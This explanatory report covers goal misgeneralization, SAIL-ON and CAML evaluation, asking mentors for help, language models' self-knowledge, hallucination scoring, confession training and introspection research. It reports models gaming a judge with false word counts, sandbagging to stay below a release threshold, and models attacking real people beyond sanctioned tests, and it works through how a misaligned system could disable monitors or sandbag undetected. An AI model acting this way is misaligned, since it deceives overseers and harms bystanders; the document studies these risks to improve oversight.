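They also proposed a general test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following a fixed pattern of behavior with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point. Low reward combined with a high probability of goal-directedness indicates goal misgeneralization. The calculation quickly becomes impractical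 in large environments, so the test is more useful for defining goal misgeneralization than for detecting it.

More varied training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result. They varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. It had learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

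The remedy is easy if the designers know which coincidence in the training data to break. But SAIL-ON was about changes that designers don't foresee, and in that case they wouldn't know which 2% of levels to add.

In some cases, even the intended goal is unclear from the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. That is the wrong goal if its designers wanted lines, but the agent could not have learned from its training whether shape or color mattered.

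### The CoinRun agent under SAIL-ON's scores

CoinRun was not one of SAIL-ON's test domains, but the program's procedure would work there. A trial would begin with ordinary levels and then, at a point the agent doesn't know, switch to levels with the coin somewhere else. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* lists a missile site in a new location as a new relation, so moving the coin would probably count as one too.

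SAIL-ON had two performance formulas. NRP compared the agent after the change with a conventional baseline agent before it, and PTI compared the two agents after the change. The table applies both formulas to invented trials. Both agents get the coin in 95% of ordinary levels. When the coin moves, the baseline and any other agent with the wrong goal get it in 59% of levels, roughly the rate in the 2023 study. In the last two rows, the coin stays at the end, but the levels have a new kind of pit. The baseline gets the coin in only 40% of these levels, while an adaptive agent learns to jump the pit and gets it in 90%.

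| Change | What evaluators count | Agent's goal | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moves | Coins | Go right | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Coin moves | Coins | Get the coin | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Coin moves | Arrivals at the end | Go right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New pit | Coins | Go right | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| New pit | Coins | Get the coin | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The fault in the first row shows up in NRP because the evaluators count what the designers wanted, but NRP doesn't identify the cause. An agent that kept dying could also score 0.62, as could a good agent in a world where some coins had become impossible to reach. PTI is 0.50 because the baseline has the same fault, so an evaluator who looked only at PTI would conclude that the agent had failed to adapt, not that it had pursued the wrong goal.

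The third row uses the wrong measure, arrivals at the end. This would have been reasonable in training, when the coin was always there, but it gives the faulty agent a perfect NRP. The pit is more troubling because the evaluators correctly count coins and still get identical scores for an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is to go right. Only a change that separates the two goals can reveal which one the agent has, and SAIL-ON did not require novelties to do this.

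The detection scores don't show whether an agent has the right goal either. An agent could flag the moved coin in the first altered level, earn a perfect detection score and still run past the coin in every later level. SAIL-ON also measured detection delay in whole episodes, so an alarm raised at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, would count as immediate. *NovPhy* notes that evaluations generally weight adaptation more heavily than detection, since the agent's job is to perform the task. That emphasis helps expose wrong goals if the task score covers everything the designers care about.

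The scoring rule for the first military scenario didn't meet that condition. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* lists civilian towns and embassies near the target as possible novelties. But an agent got the full score of 1 for destroying the target on time without friendly casualties, so under the rule as written, a strike that also hit the embassy would still score 1. The researchers planned a more complex scenario with more measures, and the later air-mission tests of Hydra counted strikes on a protected site.

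Evaluators could make a simple improvement by recording a second outcome in every trial, as Langosco and colleagues did when they tracked both whether the agent got the coin and whether it reached the end of the level. An agent that misses the coin and reaches the end in 95% of levels needs a different fix from one that falls into pits.

### Does adaptation add capability or safety?

In new conditions, a system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, as in CoinRun. Obstacles in those conditions may stop the system before it does much harm. Adaptation helps it get past the obstacles but does not make its goal any more likely to be right. On this argument, when a system's goal is not secure, adaptation adds more to its capability than to its safety.

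In the trial with the pit, the agent that can't adapt reaches the wall less than half as often as the one that can. This doesn't affect anyone's safety in a game, but if a delivery robot were wrongly heading for a busy road, its frequent failures to get past a ditch would protect people.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that lacks skill in new conditions can cause accidents, but one that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. With a highly advanced system, they add, this might include preventing its operators from shutting it down. Their experiments provide good evidence that agents can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but no evidence of the more extreme behavior, since an agent that has learned to run to a wall has no reason to resist anyone.

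The argument also understates the risk of accidents. A vehicle that can't adapt to ice may kill someone even if its goal is good. Adaptation makes such a vehicle safer, so the argument doesn't prove that adaptation is bad for safety in general. But it does show that the benefit depends on the system's goal, and the goal matters more as the system becomes able to do more damage on purpose than by accident.

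Whether an agent can correct a wrong goal after the change depends largely on the feedback it learns from. An agent that keeps receiving the true reward can do so, because it earns 10 points each time it hits a coin by accident and none when it reaches a bare wall. SAIL-ON's interactive domains gave agents this kind of feedback, so adaptation there could repair a wrong goal, and PTI over the last 10% of the episodes would show the improvement.

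Outside a test, there is often nobody to score the agent's performance. This is the scalable oversight problem, and the agent's own estimate of its progress can't replace that score. The CoinRun agent had a component called a critic, which estimates future reward and guides learning. Langosco and colleagues found that, across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no significant difference. An agent that used these estimates to adapt would get better at reaching the wall at the end of the level. A competence forecast based on them would be highest just after the agent had missed the coin.

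The agent had learned to go right, even though its critic had learned to value the spot in front of the end wall most. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

### Explicit goals and the need for detection

Defenders of SAIL-ON's approach can reply that most of its agents had goals written by people, not learned from rewards. Hydra's planner keeps its goal separate from its model of the world, and Hydra's repairs change only the model. A planner told to get the coin would look up the coin's new position and go there. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* states that the tested agent's own goal should stay the same, because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

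The Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* illustrates this in a more complicated game. The agent values a position by adding four quantities: the worth of its unmortgaged property, its expected net rent over the next five turns, its expected net rent over five trips around the board, and the value of the best color set it could complete. When a rent changes, the agent puts the new number into the same formula.

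In trials where the evaluators made hard changes to properties' positions and color sets, the agent won 82% of its games, compared with 76% before any change. It met the program's standard for correct detection in only 32% of those trials. An agent whose written goal draws on up-to-date facts can evidently keep winning after a change that its novelty detector does not correctly detect.

The same agent also had a safeguard against irreversible loss. Before comparing the values of its possible moves, it discarded any that risked bankruptcy, which would end its game. It kept a minimum reserve for unlucky cards, and a move also had to satisfy

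cash + expected rent income + part of the property's mortgage value − cost of the move − worst possible rent next round > 0

With $500 in cash, $50 of expected income, $200 of mortgage value and a worst possible rent of $600, the agent could spend just under $150. If a novelty doubled that rent to $1,200 and the agent didn't update its figures, it would consider a $140 purchase safe, although it couldn't cover the new rent even if it bought nothing. Adaptation contributes directly to safety here, because the safeguard depends on a correct model of the world.

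However, even a goal that is written down can fail to match the real objective. The four quantities stand in for being the last solvent player, and a rule change could make them a poor guide to that. With the hardest new classes of objects or actions, the agent's win rate fell to 29%, while the best competing agent won 43%. The evaluators kept the details of the novelties secret, so the formula could have stopped matching what wins games, or the game could just have been harder. Writing the goal down guarantees less for language model agents than for planners, because a model's training determines how it interprets the stated goal and what else it pursues.

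Another reply is that a system has to detect a change before it can respond cautiously to it, whether by stopping, slowing down or calling a person. This seems right, so SAIL-ON's work on detection has value for safety even if its work on adaptation mostly adds capability.

Detecting novelty does not ensure a cautious response, since a system can have the relevant information and still act as before. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in its security tests, though it reported no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). The institute then studied one model's behavior in simulated versions of the original test. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower its attack rate, according to AISI findings quoted in Tech Times UK's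 *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026).

In SAIL-ON's "Given Detection" condition, a poor result suggested that the agent couldn't adapt or that the world was too hard. The institute's result suggests that the cause could also be that the information has too little weight in the system's goals, which better detectors wouldn't fix.

### Asking for help instead of adapting alone

An agent that detects something unfamiliar can defer to someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes mathematically when this can keep the agent safe. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a vehicle crash or a serious medical error.

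Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that mistakes are recoverable or that the agent is reset after each episode, as in SAIL-ON's domains. Plaut and colleagues use a model without resets. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

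Multiplying the safety probabilities of each step sets a much stricter standard than averaging them. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has an average risk of 0.1% per step, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, and they also want the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, so that it eventually needs little supervision. They rely on several assumptions:

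- **A good mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers at once. The policy need not be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as the mentor.
- **Local generalization.** Advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using advice from situation x′ in situation x costs at most L × the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.
- **A learnable policy.** The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The set can't be so flexible that it fits any pattern of answers.

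The agent never observes how risky its actions were. Similarly, people in the real world see whether a disaster happened but not how close they came to one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the aim is impossible without a learnable policy. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Help in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

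In an illustrative case with L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and two possible actions. A wrong action adds a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, and at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times gets it in at most 1,000 sections and guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Together, these small risks leave it with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

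If the policy is learnable, an algorithm with two parts achieves both aims:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. On the other steps, it picks a candidate policy at random, favoring those with high weights, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action.
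4. If even that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. The check is a form of novelty detection, and Plaut and colleagues note that a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs could provide the measure of similarity. SAIL-ON's detectors could therefore be useful in a system that asks for help instead of adapting alone. The agent also learns from the mentor's actions rather than a reward, so it has less chance to pick up a goal like "go right", at least if the mentor's advice covers situations where that goal and the intended one require different actions.

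The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, that factor is 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10. For n = 10, it is still 61% after a billion steps. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might ask much less often, but they guarantee little for a robot that sees through a camera.

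The result also covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent that gets a single attempt, in a world where some actions are irreversible, can also learn to do its job well while asking for help less and less often. They advise that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better not to use AI there. DARPA, by contrast, asked teams in its SAIL-ON solicitation to minimize human intervention, and the program's scoring gave agents no credit for asking for help at the right time.

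### Knowing when to ask

Plaut also worked on an experiment that tested asking for help in CoinRun itself. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin always at the end and a second with the coin in random places. The second agent acted as the expert and chose the first agent's next action whenever the first asked for help. They ran each method on 1,000 test levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

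They first had the agent request help when it was uncertain which action to take, and tested five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent got more coins than it did alone, even when it requested help very rarely, and the results did not differ significantly among the measures. But the agent mostly requested help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely did so when it encountered the coin in the middle of the level, because it was not uncertain about going right.

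Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Even so, it did no better than asking the expert for help at random moments, and random asking significantly outperformed all five measures of uncertainty. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert gets some chances to steer the agent before it makes its mistake.

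To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two more systems directly on levels with moved coins, which a designer couldn't do for an unforeseen change. Both learned when to hand control to the expert, and both easily beat every other method. The system given the raw image handed over control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system given only the first agent's internal representation did so more often when no coin was in view (13.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% when one was). It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where coins often were.

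The likely explanation is that the first agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. Training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Even a sensitive detector can't flag a moved coin if it relies on such a representation. This is a serious problem for any system that decides when to ask based on its own uncertainty, because the training that gave it the wrong goal may also have removed the information it needs to recognize the mistake.

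The experiment covers only one game and one training method, and it did not account for the expert's time. Still, it supports having supervisors check on a learned system at random times, as well as when it requests help, until detectors improve. A system that confidently pursues the wrong goal may not request help until it is too late.

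## Whether a system's reports about its limits can be trusted

A supervisor can rely on a system's account of its own limits only if the account meets three requirements:

- **Accuracy.** The system has correct information about what it can do.
- **Honesty.** Its report matches that information.
- **Use.** The system acts on the information, for example by declining a task it will probably fail.

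CAML worked mainly on making systems' reports about their limits accurate. It left human operators to act on those reports and assumed the reports would be honest. DARPA's description of the program does not mention dishonest reports, and none of the four measures that Israelsen and colleagues list for CAML addresses them directly.

That assumption was reasonable for the machines CAML was meant for. The doughnut truck's confidence score came from a formula its designers wrote, and an inflated score did not benefit the truck. With a language model, however, the same network does the task and writes the report, and training shapes both.

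### How well language models predict their own success

Early research on this subject mostly used questions with short answers. The best-known example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), reached the fairly optimistic conclusion stated in its title. An agent needs a harder kind of self-knowledge because it has to judge, before starting a job, whether it will finish.

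Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on whether language models can predict their own success. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

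The second experiment added a cost for failure. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 if it succeeded at a task it accepted and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, so it could learn from them.

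Overconfidence can leave a model with no earnings even if it perfectly separates the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose it gives every task it can solve a 90% chance of success and every other task 60%. All of its estimates are above the break-even point of 50%, so it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it lowered them all by 25 points, it would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn the maximum.

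Some of the real models made a similar correction. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose, although it had not gotten better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. The models therefore met the requirement of use in this experiment, and most of their losses came from inaccurate estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations showed that this doesn't guarantee a model will act on other kinds of information.

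The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task (a tool call is a single action, such as running a command). Ten models gave a new estimate after every call. Most models' estimates did not improve during the task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

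This is a discouraging contrast with the delivery robot, which checked its observations against a stored forecast. The language models were not required to make that comparison.

These results have limits. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, since a model could otherwise solve the task before "predicting" whether it could. Several generations of models have also replaced the newest ones they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on LessWrong, is more positive. It found that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions based on it, though the ability varied with the type of question. Both findings can be true, because a model may judge its factual knowledge well and still misjudge its chances of completing a long task.

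### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a simpler form of self-knowledge, which is whether a model admits that it doesn't have an answer. Its test has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

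The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that rate in November 2026, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models did far better in the same test, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

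A system with a low hallucination rate may also give fewer correct answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Leaving aside partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Fable might suit someone who can check each answer, but Carbon is probably better for someone who can't.

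The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing. A model may answer wrongly because it is confident in something false, and a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. If a model gets 20 questions wrong and skips 20, its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the skipped questions, its rate rises to 67%, although it makes no more errors.

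Rates can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Those figures came from an earlier set of questions than the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the higher rate isn't good evidence that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

### Why training can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model is likely to make some errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20%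 of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". SAIL-ON's detection scores had a similar flaw, since a random alarm usually scored higher than no alarm.

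Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If the test-setter wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. With t at 75%, it costs 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

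Suppose a well-calibrated model takes a test of 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 60% confident on 20 and 10% confident on the other 20. The table gives its expected results under three policies.

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 71 | 29 | 71 | 42 | −16 | 100% |
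| If over 50% confident | 69 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 36 | 35% |
| If over 75% confident | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 7% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but each scoring rule favors a different policy. Without a penalty, training would push the model toward answering everything.

The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. An overconfident model would answer too often and lose points, as the models in the contract experiment lost money. Training with the penalty should reduce that overconfidence, though Kalai and colleagues support this change with a theoretical argument rather than an experiment. They also suggest checking the result without asking the model to state its confidence as a number, by varying t and seeing whether the model's errors fall as the required confidence rises.

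They want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test can't outweigh dozens of tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis partly does this in its overall index, where accuracy on the factual questions counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers have a lot of control over guessing, so a high rate probably reflects how a company trained its model more than a limit on what models can do.

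### Reports that hide ability or misconduct

A model that guesses may have poor information about itself. Dishonesty is a different failure, in which the model has the information but reports something else. One form is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's true ability, which a model might do if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions. Another is concealing that it broke a rule or cheated on a task.

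In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing any reward it gained by cheating.

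One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, which fooled a weak judge. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong. The same judge scored both the answers and the confessions during training. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, while its confessions became more accurate and eventually identified nearly all failures.

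Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the chances of reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might also succeed half the time, but an admission that comes with evidence is easy to write and verify. As long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, the model can expect more reward for confessing honestly than for lying.

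OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved, so the share of misconduct it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. The share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. The 9% figure is probably closer, since the tests were meant to cause misconduct, but the average alone isn't enough to calculate the share.

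OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't recognized, so honesty alone doesn't make a confession accurate. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may cover only the problems developers thought to ask about. In their tests, automated monitors often did worse when given confessions instead of the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped.

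Their results on sandbagging are more worrying. Confessions improved after training on most tests but seemed to get worse on the sandbagging test. In many of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under a 50% score, above which its developers would supposedly not release it. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive matters most to an evaluator, because if it isn't disclosed, deliberate wrong answers look like a lack of ability.

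*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong discussion of confession training, objects more broadly that a judge can't easily reward the statement "this is fine" only when it is true, because checking it is as hard as checking the original work. An admission is easy to check because it points to the evidence. The discussion concedes that confession training can reveal things humans would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with. The method may become less reliable as models get better at this. OpenAI itself calls the work a small-scale proof of concept that exposes bad behavior but doesn't prevent it.

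### Do reports reflect what happens inside the model?

Even a sincere-sounding report could be just a plausible piece of text, unconnected to the process it describes. Research at Anthropic tests for a connection by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its report changes too. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) have a simple core:

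1. The researchers find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activity.
3. In some trials they add the pattern while the model is running. In control trials they add nothing.
4. They ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Models sometimes correctly identified the trials with an injection and named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before it had written anything about capital letters, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

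Control trials, which contain no injection, are essential because a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection without any introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a version in which the model is told, correctly, that half of the trials contain an injection. Always answering "yes" would then be right half the time. Naming the injected concept is much stronger evidence of introspection, because there are thousands of possible concepts.

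Models' ability to report injected concepts is unreliable, and even a correct report can include invented details. Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense", which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats as a possible embellishment encouraged by the prompt. The experiments provide evidence that a report can depend on a model's internal state, but a model that can name a concept researchers planted may still be unable to report its chance of success or its reasons for an action.

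*Tell me about yourself* comes closer to what a supervisor needs. It describes models trained to write insecure computer code from examples that never called the code insecure. When asked, the models could still describe their code as insecure. They could sometimes also report whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a certain trigger, even when the trigger was absent. Such reports could help developers find problems they didn't know about, but the method worked only some of the time, and the models had no incentive to hide what they had learned.

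### Could accurate self-knowledge help a misaligned system?

Barkan and colleagues point out that self-knowledge also helps with harmful tasks. A failed cyberattack can alert the victim, so an attacker benefits from an AI agent that can predict which attacks will fail. A system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend similarly benefits from predicting which attempts to get around their oversight will fail.

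Suppose such a system gets nine chances to disable a monitor. Each one independently has a 50% chance of being within its ability, and any failed attempt exposes it. If it is overconfident and tries every time, it has a 1 in 512 chance of never being caught. If it can tell exactly which attempts will work, it makes only those, 4.5 on average, and is never caught.

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, also requires self-knowledge. Suppose a model's target score on a test is 50%, and it estimates that it gets 90% of questions right when it tries. It would try on about 56 questions out of 100 and deliberately fail the rest. If its true success rate is 70%, it would score only 39%. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice, which would make overconfidence a weak protection against sandbagging.

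Preserving that protection on purpose would be a mistake. Whether or not its goals are sound, an overconfident agent takes on work it can't do and fails to give its supervisors the warning they need. The protection is also unlikely to last. Some models became less overconfident after seeing the results of a few contracts, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build models that recognize their limits. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly and recommend continued testing.

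The danger depends less on how much a system can predict about itself than on whether its overseers can predict as much. If both can forecast which attempts to disable a monitor would succeed, the overseers can fix the monitor's weaknesses before the system exploits them. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring how well models forecast their success at evading monitors, which would give overseers some of that information. Developers could use the results to improve the monitors without training models to make these forecasts better, although forecasting skill learned on ordinary tasks might carry over.

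### What carries over from CAML

CAML's most useful idea for language models is to record a model's forecast of its performance before a task and grade it against the result. This doesn't require a theory of how the model works. Over many tasks, the Brier score that Acharya and colleagues used for their robot arm would show whether a model succeeds about 80% of the time when it forecasts an 80% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues ran much the same kind of experiment with coding tasks.

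Track records also transfer well. In DARPA's example of two self-driving cars, each car reported how often it had done the task and how accurately. A company could keep the same kind of record for a coding agent, such as 40 successes in 60 attempts at moving a database. The record would come from the company's logs, so it wouldn't depend on the agent's own reports. Simulation transfers less easily, because few office or programming jobs have a model of the world accurate enough to run a hundred times in advance.

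However, checking forecasts against outcomes can miss deliberate failure. A model that could solve 90 problems out of 100 might forecast a 40% success rate, then fail 50 of those 90 on purpose and look perfectly calibrated. CAML's robots couldn't do this because their forecasts came from separate calculations and their controllers weren't designed to make low forecasts come true.

Evaluators therefore need evidence other than the model's own statements. Barkan and colleagues cite research that infers a model's confidence from its internal activity, which could reveal when its reported confidence is different. Evaluators could also compare the model's scores when a high result has good consequences for it and when a high result has bad ones. A predictor that learns only from past results would treat deliberate failures as real limits, so at least some of those results need to come from tasks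 on which evaluators have good reason to think the model tried its best.
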